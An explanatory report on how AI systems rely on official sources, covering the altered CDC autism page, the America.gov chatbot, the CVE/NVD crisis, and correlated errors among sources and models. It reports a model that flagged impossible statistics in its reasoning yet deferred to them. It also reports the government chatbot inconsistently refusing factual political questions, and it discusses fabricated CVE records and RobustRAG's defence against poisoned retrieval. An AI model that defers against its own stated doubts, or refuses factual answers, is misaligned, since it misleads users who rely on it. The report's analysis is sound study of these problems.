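Deference would be less risky if models checked what a source claimed. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, do so. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as how many customers a company keeps. One source described its method and added statistics, which in some versions were impossible. For example, it claimed a range of 0.06 points for a percentage estimated from a sample of 2,400.

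The researchers measured how far the model moved toward that source:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (source's estimate − average of the others)

An SPI of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the source being tested. In one example, the other sources averaged about 82 percent, while the tested source, an analyst, claimed 49 percent with an impossibly narrow range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the range looked suspicious, but then answered 52 to 55 percent, which is an SPI between 0.82 and 0.91.

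Across the experiment, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method raised a source's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did. When the models reviewed a claim on its own, they identified the narrow range at least 95 percent of the time, but they missed a subtler error in the marketing example in most cases.

Telling the models to check the numbers helped only partly. Pradhan and Goley conclude that even a checklist naming the exact errors made models more skeptical of everything, including valid statistics. GPT-5.4 was somewhat more selective than that, as the checklist lowered its SPI from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. But an operator would not know in advance which errors to list.

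An official page with a methods section and references could be equally persuasive to a model whether or not its numbers made sense. Models may do better on subjects they know well from training than on invented customer figures.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 19, 2025, the CDC stated on its website that studies had shown "no link" between vaccines and autism. It then revised the page to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The CDC also wrote that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) is one of many reports of the change and is furious in tone.

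The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top with an asterisk, although it contradicted the text beneath it. A note explained that the CDC had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". The CDC also cited the Data Quality Act, a law on the quality of information agencies publish. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, told the New York Times he had ordered the change himself.

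The department's argument depends on what counts as ruling something out. A study can't show that an effect is exactly zero, only how large it could plausibly be. In 2019 Hviid and colleagues compared autism diagnoses among 657,461 Danish children, most of whom had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. The data therefore fit anything from a 15 percent lower risk to a 2 percent higher one. If that isn't enough to say that MMR does not cause autism, very few claims about a medicine's safety would count as evidence-based.

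The new text did make a narrower point, that the best-known studies concern MMR, which children usually first receive at about age one. But researchers have also studied other early vaccines. A Danish study of about 1.2 million children, published in July 2025, found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminum, an ingredient in several infant vaccines. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a summary by the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines, adds that a 2025 World Health Organization review also found that vaccines do not cause autism.

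Kennedy has since looked for evidence of a link. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that this research, conducted out of public view, had not yet produced any. The same month, *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) included Kennedy's account of the science on autism and vaccination among several false, misleading or baseless claims.

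The CDC changed the page itself, so a browser would have accepted the site's certificate, and a digital signature from the CDC would have been valid. The Social Security Administration likewise made the false entries itself when it listed 6,231 living immigrants as dead. Readers noticed the CDC's change quickly because the page was public and archives held the earlier version.

### How the change could reach AI answers

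A chatbot that searches the web could have used the new text as soon as its search tool retrieved it. A model relying only on its training data would have kept giving the same answers until its developers retrained it, and even then the CDC's page would have been one of thousands of documents on the subject.

One passage might contain the contradictory heading and another the text that disputes it, both under the CDC's name. The answer could then depend on which passage the software retrieved.

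No one appears to have published a measurement of how AI answers changed after November 19. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots that covered vaccines, but the researchers asked their questions in February 2025, nine months before the change. Repeating the audit now would not isolate the effect of the CDC's page, because the companies have replaced their models since then. A better test would ask one model the same questions twice, first with the old version of the page and then with the new one. Archived copies make this easy. The test would show how much the model's answers depend on the page, but not how often real users receive answers based on it.

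### America.gov and the case for it

America.gov opened on September 29, 2026. Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that the site draws on more than 29,000 official sources and that Google is its technology partner. People can ask about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines without creating an account. They can also upload an agency letter and ask what it means. The site describes itself as politically neutral and advises visitors to double-check important information.

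*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump presented the America.gov chatbot as a replacement for tens of thousands of "terrible government websites" and more than 10,000 forms. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. For now it only gives information, but from 2027 people are supposed to be able to use it to apply for a passport or enroll in Medicare. Trump signed an order requiring agencies to help connect their services.

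Government services are a good case for a single official source. Someone renewing a passport needs to know the State Department's fee, and a commercial website may list an old one or add its own charge. Restricting the chatbot to official pages would also keep out false customer-service phone numbers like those scammers planted for airlines, unless someone had posted them on a government site.

The case is weaker for health. Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the site's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On launch day, Kennedy told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others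 wrong.

In such a test, a chatbot may answer wrongly because it misread a correct source, which better software could fix, or because it repeated an error in the source. A tester can tell which happened by comparing each answer with the page it cites.

### The first two days

Journalists soon found that the chatbot contradicted the president. Trump had said two days earlier that grocery prices had come "way down" since Joe Biden was in office. The chatbot said they had not and cited figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It also said that Biden won the 2020 election and that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result. When asked about Trump's claim that the United States required 72 "jabs" for children, it said that the country did not and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians.

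It then refused some of the same questions, though not consistently:

| Time | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, morning | Have grocery prices fallen? | No, with BLS figures |
| September 29, afternoon | The same | Refusal |
| September 29, evening | Similar questions | Answers again |
| September 30, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020? | Refusal for one Axios reporter |
| September 30, morning | The same | "Biden" for a colleague in Arkansas |
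| September 30, late afternoon | The same | "Biden" for the first reporter |

The first three rows come from Legum and the others from Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. In AFP's simpler account, published in The Straits Times as *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot answered on the first day and declined some political questions on the second, though it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Lotz's account is more complete because several people at Axios asked the same questions from different places and got different results.

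Legum called the refusals censorship, but nobody outside the project has established what caused them. David Nesting, a former technology official at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz several harmless explanations:

- The questions may lie close to the boundary of what the model treats as too political, so chance decides whether it answers.
- Gemini and Grok may handle such questions differently.
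- The site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

Stored answers could explain why two people saw different responses at the same time, but not why the chatbot first refused. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organization that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause and added that the chatbot's guardrails might also be steering answers toward what the president or his party wants. The chatbot's instructions are not public. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the guardrails, but the agency did not immediately respond. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

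### Control of the sources and control of the chatbot

The government can affect America.gov's answers in two ways. Agencies can change the pages it uses, as the CDC did with its page on autism. The people who run the chatbot can also change its instructions, models or list of sources without editing any pages.

Changing a page on the CDC's website has much wider effects than giving America.gov a new instruction, which affects only the people who use America.gov. Commercial chatbots also read the CDC's website, and Data Commons imports the agency's statistics. But a changed page is easier to detect, because anyone can compare it with an archived copy. Users of America.gov see only its answers, which can vary by chance, so they would have to ask the same question many times to tell a new instruction from ordinary variation.

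The refusals in September seem to have come from the chatbot, because the official record of the 2020 election did not change between Tuesday and Wednesday, and some users could still get it. In the CDC's case, the page itself changed, so a chatbot that followed its sources perfectly would have passed on the new text.

The chatbot's first answers also suggest that a government's many sources do not all repeat its leader's claims. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the BLS after a weak jobs report, yet 13 months later the bureau's figures still contradicted his claims about grocery prices. Some of the 29,000 sources predate the current administration, and many come from agencies with their own staff and procedures. This gives America.gov some protection against one bad page, as long as other official pages cover the same question and the chatbot retrieves them. But the federal agencies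 all belong to one executive branch, so the protection is weaker than the number of sources implies.

Publishing the chatbot's instructions, its list of sources and the date of each change would make the two kinds of control easier to tell apart. If the cause was chance, outsiders could then confirm that, which would also help the government.

### Who should decide when to stop deferring

Because of the dispute over the CDC's page, AI companies have to choose whether to keep treating the agency as the authority on vaccines or tell their systems to give more weight to other sources. Either choice affects what millions of people read.

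The best argument for deferring to official sources is that public agencies are more accountable than private companies. Congress, courts and voters can act against a health agency that gets something wrong. They have much less control over a company, which could override official advice on many subjects without telling anyone. Agencies also have information that companies lack, since doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases to public authorities.

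Official advice sometimes has to change, and a model trained on the old advice can mistake a correct change for an error. In 2017 an expert panel sponsored by a US government institute recommended giving peanut products to high-risk infants early, although many families had heard for years that they should wait. A system that overrode the authorities whenever they departed from the earlier consensus would have rejected this advice.

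The case for overriding starts with the premise that people defer to an agency because its experts and procedures usually produce sound advice. If a political appointee orders a conclusion that the evidence does not support, that reason no longer applies, but the page still has the agency's name and web address. The change to the peanut advice followed a large randomized trial that other scientists could examine, whereas Kennedy changed the autism page without a comparable new study. If parents refuse the measles vaccine because of his change, their children and others can catch a dangerous disease.

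Both arguments are stronger for some questions than for others:

| Question | What the agency does | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a passport cost? | Sets the fee | Whether the page is current |
| How fast are prices rising? | Measures it | The method, and rough comparisons with private data |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Summarizes research, much of it by others | The research itself |

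Overriding the agency makes no sense for the first question. For the second, an AI company rarely has a better figure, though it can warn users if experts doubt the official one. The third gives the strongest grounds for an override, because researchers in several countries have published evidence that does not depend on the CDC. On this page, overriding the CDC seems clearly better than deferring to it, but that conclusion covers only one claim and does not justify ignoring the CDC's counts of measles infections.

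Consumer Reports advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. This advice was simple when all three agreed. Now they may conflict, and the chatbot has to resolve the disagreement or tell the user about it.

Showing the conflict is often fairest. A chatbot could say that the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, that large studies have found no link, and that medical organizations reject the new wording. It should also say which side has the evidence, since listing only the two positions would suggest that scientists are evenly divided. A company could reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions by writing its rule for overriding official sources in advance, applying it to governments of any party, and publishing each case. America.gov has less freedom to show the conflict, because its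 promise to use only official sources rules out most of the journals and medical societies that disagree with the CDC.

### Doctors and states that turned elsewhere

Doctors had to decide whether to keep deferring to an official source before most AI companies said anything about the question. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and that some are creating their own sources. Several states had already begun to do the same. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations.

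Other states have gone to court. According to news reports collected by Viral Truths, a site that promotes vaccination, New York and Vermont joined more than a dozen states in October 2026 in a lawsuit against Kennedy's vaccine decisions. In a separate case, a federal court had blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving on the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines, and an appeals court heard the government's challenge that month. A ruling that officials broke the law may restore an earlier policy, but courts work slowly and do not usually rule on the science.

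State health departments are also official sources, so a rule that puts government first does not settle a disagreement between California and the federal government. A chatbot could follow the advice of the user's state, but then parents in neighboring states might get different answers about the same vaccine. The new sources are also scattered, so a developer who had listed the CDC's website as the authority on vaccines would have to find the alternatives, choose among them and notice when any changed.

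## The CVE vulnerability database and its funding crisis

An official source can also fail because its staff can't keep up with the work or because the government stops paying for it. Security teams around the world rely on two American sources for information about software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known flaw a number, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details such as its severity. The NVD fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. In April 2025 the contract to run the CVE program came within hours of lapsing.

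### What a CVE record contains

A CVE number consists of a year and a serial number. The flaw in Context7, the documentation service for coding agents, is CVE-2026-75130. The number lets a software maker, its customers and their security tools know that they mean the same flaw, even if they describe it differently. A record usually takes this route:

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization with permission to assign numbers. Many CNAs are software companies that number the flaws in their own products.
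2. The CNA assigns a number and publishes a record with a short description.
3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, adds the record to the NVD.
4. NIST's analysts may then *enrich* the record with a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of affected products in a format that software can read.
5. A company's scanner compares the product list with the software on the company's computers and reports any matches.

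If a vulnerability record has no product list, a scanner that depends on the list finds no match, and the company using the scanner may conclude that its systems are safe.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, manages the CVE program and relies on the CNAs to allocate numbers, as CERT-EU's *CVE* explains. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays MITRE for this work. The program's 24-member board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

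### AI tools and the fake SQLite records

CVE records are useful for training and testing AI models. If a record links to the code change that fixed a flaw, developers can train a model on the code before and after the fix, or test whether the model can find the flaw. Security teams also use AI agents to read new records, decide which flaws are urgent and propose fixes.

In July 2026 someone put several dozen false records into the CVE system, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) examined 55 advisories from one new GitHub account and concluded that 54 were fabricated, probably by a language model. One described a flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had 2,706 lines. Others named functions that did not exist in the affected version. When Berger ran the code that was supposed to trigger the flaws, nothing crashed.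 These checks are much stronger evidence than the results of the AI-text detector Berger also used, since such detectors make mistakes.

The NVD had nevertheless rated several of the flaws as critical, and CISA's reviewers had agreed. The software company Red Hat gave one the maximum score of 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later. All three organizations had probably worked from the same advisory. According to Berger, MITRE's public form does not properly verify who is submitting a flaw, and nobody has to reproduce the flaw at any later stage. Coopersmith (2026) reported in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch on July 30, the day Berger published.

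Berger warns that an AI agent could search for the nonexistent function, write a patch for it and needlessly change working code, but gives no example. An agent with access to the source code could catch such a fake by checking whether the function exists. Training data may be less exposed, because the fake records typically had no link to a fix, and a dataset that required such a link would have left them out.

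### The backlog at the NVD

According to Berger, NIST's checks broke down in February 2024, when the agency largely paused its detailed analysis. New records kept arriving in the NVD, but many had no score or product list from NIST. That November, NIST was still posting updates on clearing the backlog.

In its fullest public explanation, NIST (2026) blamed growth in the number of submissions, which rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Five years of growth better explains why the backlog persisted than why it began so suddenly. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. Organizations disclosed fewer than 50,000 flaws that year, which means NIST nearly kept pace with new records but had no capacity left for the old ones.

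On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to complete every record. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The new policy made several changes:

- NIST enriches the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm first, including those that attackers are known to have used. It lists the rest without adding details.
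- It moved every backlogged record published before March 1, 2026, into a "Not Scheduled" category. It did not say how many there were.
- It no longer routinely gives its own severity score to a flaw that the CNA has already scored.
- It reanalyzes a changed record only if it knows that the change affects the details it added.

Users can email NIST to ask for a particular record to be completed, but it promises to do so only "as resources allow".

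The third change avoids duplicated work but removes a second opinion. A software company has a reason to understate the severity of flaws in its own products, and users could previously check its score against NIST's.

NIST labels the records it has set aside "Lowest Priority". The label refers to NIST's own workload, but a person or an AI agent in a hurry could easily take it to mean that the flaw is not serious. NIST says such flaws may still have a significant impact on the systems they affect.

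### The contract scare of April 2025

On Tuesday, April 15, 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned the CVE board in a letter that the government contract was about to expire. He predicted damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, emergency response and critical infrastructure. runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025), a board member's account, reports that the letter leaked almost immediately. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that MITRE said the website would stay up but no new records would appear after April 16.

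CISA extended the contract late that Tuesday night by using an option already in it, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. A spokesperson told Government Technology that the extension provided 11 months of funding, which moved the next deadline to March 2026.

The CVE program never stopped, so the funding scare did no direct damage to its records. By then, the NVD's backlog had been doing damage for more than a year, but it grew gradually and the site stayed online. The threatened shutdown and the backlog are both forms of withdrawal. A system can detect that a source has gone offline because its requests fail. If the source stays online but its curator has stopped doing part of the work, the system has more trouble detecting the problem unless it checks how many recent records are incomplete.

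The March 2026 deadline passed without a crisis. The CVE Board's minutes (2026) show that members learned on January 21 that there was "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that the program now appeared to have a protected place in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member, said the program had previously competed for leftover money.

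Outsiders can't confirm how secure the arrangement is, because the contract is secret. One board member has asked for it repeatedly, and MITRE has refused. CISA could publish the end date and renewal terms without revealing much else, so that the many organizations that depend on the program could plan for the next deadline.

### The program in late 2026

Congress has considered giving the program a firmer legal basis. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal to write CISA's role into the annual defense bill. On June 29, the House Rules Committee allowed the House to consider an amendment on the program, according to runZero (2026). Officials replied that rigid rules could make the program slower to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, August 2026).

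CISA published its own plan on September 23, promising a "Quality Era" with better governance and more complete records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that some experts supported the goals but doubted the details. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but does not publish the results. Tom Alrich, who works on standard names for software, complained that the plan ignores the growing share of new records with no machine-readable product identifier. CISA must carry out the plan after budget cuts, and the official in charge of its vulnerability response was due to leave for a new job in November.

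Meanwhile, AI has greatly increased the number of flaws to record. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the surge from April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The total for 2026 was just over 67,000 in mid-September and passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the average rose from about 1,800 a week before mid-September to about 4,000 a week afterwards. At its 2025 pace, NIST would complete fewer than 42 percent of the year's records.

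AI is not the only cause. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions CNAs working through their backlogs and people examining open-source software that nobody had studied closely. Many of the new records describe old flaws, and publishing them lets people fix them.

Attackers have used only a small share of these flaws. Published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws used in real attacks rose 37 percent, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Talos, Cisco's security research unit, counted 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October update, and attackers had already used one of them. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through existing code.

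These figures support NIST's decision to prioritize some records, but known attacks are an imperfect guide. CISA adds a flaw to its list only after an attack, and attackers now exploit flaws faster. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future said the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). A product list that arrives a week later is too late for many victims. In August NIST asked the public how to modernize the NVD, including with AI, and *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) gave October 13 as the deadline for replies. A model could draft product lists much faster than NIST's staff, though the SQLite case suggests that someone should also check whether the flaw is real.

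### Three possible replacements

The 2025 scare encouraged work on alternatives. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the European Vulnerability Database, which assigns its own identifiers to flaws. The database combines CVE records with notices from software makers and national response teams. ENISA also takes part in the CVE program. It told CSO Online that it remained committed to the program but could not see how the program was funded.

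Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center launched GCVE, a decentralized numbering scheme, in April 2025, as The Stack's *CVE Board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported. Participating organizations assign their own numbers without waiting for a central body. GCVE includes existing CVE numbers by adding a prefix, so CVE-2026-75130 becomes GCVE-0-2026-75130.

The CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that members of the CVE board helped create, wanted to end the program's reliance on a single government sponsor. Alrich (2025) claimed in *CISA vision for the CVE program* that supporters, including some governments, had committed enough money to pay for the whole MITRE contract, which Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* valued at $40 million. Neither source names the donors. After CISA secured the program's funding, the foundation began to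 reconsider its plans, and Allor, one of its founders, asked, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

| Replacement | Where its records come from | Who pays | Could it carry on without CVE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European database | CVE records and other notices | The EU, through ENISA | Yes, but with far fewer new records at first |
| GCVE | Its participants, plus existing CVE records | The Luxembourg center, with participants doing their own numbering | Yes for numbering, but its coverage would depend on who joined |
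| CVE Foundation | None of its own; it hoped to take over CVE | Donors, by Alrich's account | Only if the CNAs agreed to work with it |

None of the three could replace the program immediately. The old records are the easiest part to save because the CVE program publishes its full list on GitHub, where anyone can copy it. New records depend on hundreds of organizations agreeing where to send them, and a database that mainly copies CVE would run short of new entries soon after CVE did. VulnCheck prepared for a shorter interruption by reserving blocks of CVE numbers, which would have kept some available for a while if other organizations accepted them.

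### Whether more numbering schemes would bring back confusion

Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, objected in April 2025 that competing standards would defeat the purpose of CVE, which is to give each flaw one number that everyone can use. Lyons reported the remark the day after MITRE's warning. If two schemes number a flaw separately and nobody links the numbers, a company may count it twice, or repair it under one number and leave it open under the other. An AI agent that searched for only one number could miss a warning filed under the other.

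The objection is a good reason to link the numbers, but a weaker reason to keep a single operator. GCVE's prefix lets software convert an existing CVE number automatically. Linking is harder when two organizations independently number the same flaw on the same day, because someone has to notice that the records match. Duplicates already occur within CVE when two people report the same flaw, and the program needs staff to resolve them. With several schemes, duplicates would be more common and no single body would have the authority to resolve them.

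CISA made a different argument in September 2025, warning that private operators would put their shareholders ahead of national security. This doesn't apply to ENISA, a public agency, or the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit, because neither has shareholders. CISA was also defending its own role. Some Europeans don't want to depend on a database funded by the US government, and CSO Online reports early talks about changing an EU law to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE numbers. If the EU did that without requiring a link to the matching CVE number, it could create the split that Ellis feared.

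Having several sources of severity scores and product lists carries less risk of confusion than having several sources of CVE numbers. NIST, CISA and Red Hat can each publish a score for the same flaw, and a reader can compare the scores because all three use the flaw's CVE number. The best arrangement is probably to keep one shared number for each flaw, let several organizations add the details, and agree in advance on who would take over the numbering if the US contract ended.

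## How well several sources protect against one bad one

Consulting several sources protects an AI system well if the sources err independently, and much less if they share an origin. The NVD, CISA and Red Hat all gave high severity ratings to the fake SQLite flaws, but their agreement added almost no evidence because they had probably relied on the same advisory.

### The arithmetic of agreement

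Suppose an AI system asks three sources whether a person is alive. Each source is wrong with probability p = 0.05, independently of the others, and wrong sources all give the same false answer. The *quorum* is the number of sources that must agree before the system accepts an answer. The chance of accepting a false one depends heavily on it:

- Any one source is enough: 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.143, or 14.3 percent
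- Two of the three must agree: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.00725, or 0.73 percent
- All three must agree: p³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percent

Browsers apply the any-one rule to certificate authorities, which is why adding authorities made the web less safe.

Requiring all three sources to agree almost eliminates false answers, but leaves about 14 percent of questions unanswered because the sources disagree. Using two sources that must both agree is a compromise. It gives a false answer with probability p², or 0.25 percent, and leaves 2p(1 − p), or 9.5 percent, of questions unanswered. If the system can leave some questions unanswered, a pair is therefore safer than a two-of-three vote.

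The assumption that wrong sources agree with each other is pessimistic for honest mistakes, since two clerks who mistype a date will rarely type the same wrong date. It is realistic for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, and for attacks that plant the same false story in several sources.

Independence matters more. Suppose that on a share s of questions, all the sources copied a *common upstream*, one origin that is itself wrong with probability p. The two-of-three figure becomes

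s × p + (1 − s) × [3p²(1 − p) + p³].

With s = 0.5, this is 0.025 + 0.0036, or about 2.9 percent, roughly four times the figure for independent sources.

| Rule | False answers, independent sources | False answers, common upstream half the time | No answer, independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, no check | 5% | 5% | None |
| Two sources, both must agree | 0.25% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 2.9% | None |
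| Three of three | 0.0125% | 2.5% | About 14% |

Neither a stricter rule nor more sources helps much when the sources share an origin. A three-of-five vote would still accept a false answer 2.6 percent of the time, and adding more sources cannot bring the rate below s × p, which is 2.5 percent here.

### How many bad sources a vote can survive

An attacker picks which sources to corrupt, so it helps to count bad sources as well as estimate probabilities. To outnumber f bad sources, a system needs at least f + 1 uncorrupted ones, or 2f + 1 in all. It can therefore tolerate one bad source out of three, or two out of five. This assumes that every uncorrupted source has the right answer. If some have no entry for the person, the system needs more sources.

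The number is higher when copies of a database must agree among themselves, with no outside reader to count the votes. Without signed messages, they need at least 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f bad ones, so tolerating one takes four. With only three, copy A could send B a record that a person is alive and send C a record that the person is dead. When B forwards its record, C cannot tell whether A sent two different records or B altered the one it received. Signatures would settle this, because B could forward A's signed record and C could check that it came from A.

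A chatbot that queries each source itself and counts the answers can tolerate f bad sources with 2f + 1 in total. Operators of mirrored databases need more copies than that if the copies have to agree among themselves which version is current.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers had the same hope for software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

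Researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

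Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same test is

P(two or more) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one), where P(none) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

That works out to about 127 shared failures over a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The researchers counted 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

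About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited arithmetic precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others.

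Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. A recent repeat of the experiment with AI supports the original finding but also shows that voting can help even when failures are not independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed a set of 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the agents had made the same geometric mistake in finding the smallest circle around three points.

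The researchers then tested every group of three programs, using a majority vote to choose each group's answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works well against a fault that only one member has, but the worst groups still failed 419 times because two of their members shared a mistake.

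A vote among several sources can catch an isolated fault, such as a vandalized encyclopedia article, as long as the other sources have not copied it. Proving in advance that sources will fail independently is much harder. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where a system needs extremely high reliability. The shared failures that matter in such systems are too rare for any practical amount of testing to reveal.

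### Language models with the same misconceptions

A developer might instead ask several language models and take the most common answer. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and often they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent.

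Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A stronger second model makes fewer mistakes, but it may therefore be worse at catching another strong model's mistakes. The same problem affects developers who use one model to grade another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

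*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models did worse on law questions than the best single model, answering 84.3 percent correctly compared with 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but majority voting could not identify it.

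Forecasts are also alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of similar size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

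One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a second source, particularly for events that happened after both models finished training.

### Circular citation

Copying can also make a false claim appear to have a source that it never had. On Wikipedia it can happen like this:

1. Someone adds a false statement to an article without citing a source.
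2. A journalist copies the statement into a news story without mentioning Wikipedia.
3. A Wikipedia editor notices that the statement needs a source, finds the news story and cites it.

If a newspaper repeats a statement from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites the newspaper, a system that compares the two will find that they agree. Wikipedia's edit history can reveal the circular sourcing, because it shows that the statement was there before the news story. A system that keeps only the latest version of each page would miss this.

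Protection against one bad source depends on how many people or institutions observed the fact for themselves. A death certificate and a reporter's conversation with the family are two observations, and ten websites that quote the reporter add none. The copies can still sway a chatbot even without a formal vote among sources, because language models give more weight to repeated claims.

### Answering from each document separately

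Some defenses for RAG systems try to make voting work on ordinary text. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, which stops a bad passage from affecting how the model reads the good ones. One version counts keywords:

1. The system retrieves ten passages.
2. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says "I don't know".
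3. Software counts how many of the answers contain each keyword.
4. It discards the keywords with low counts.
5. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

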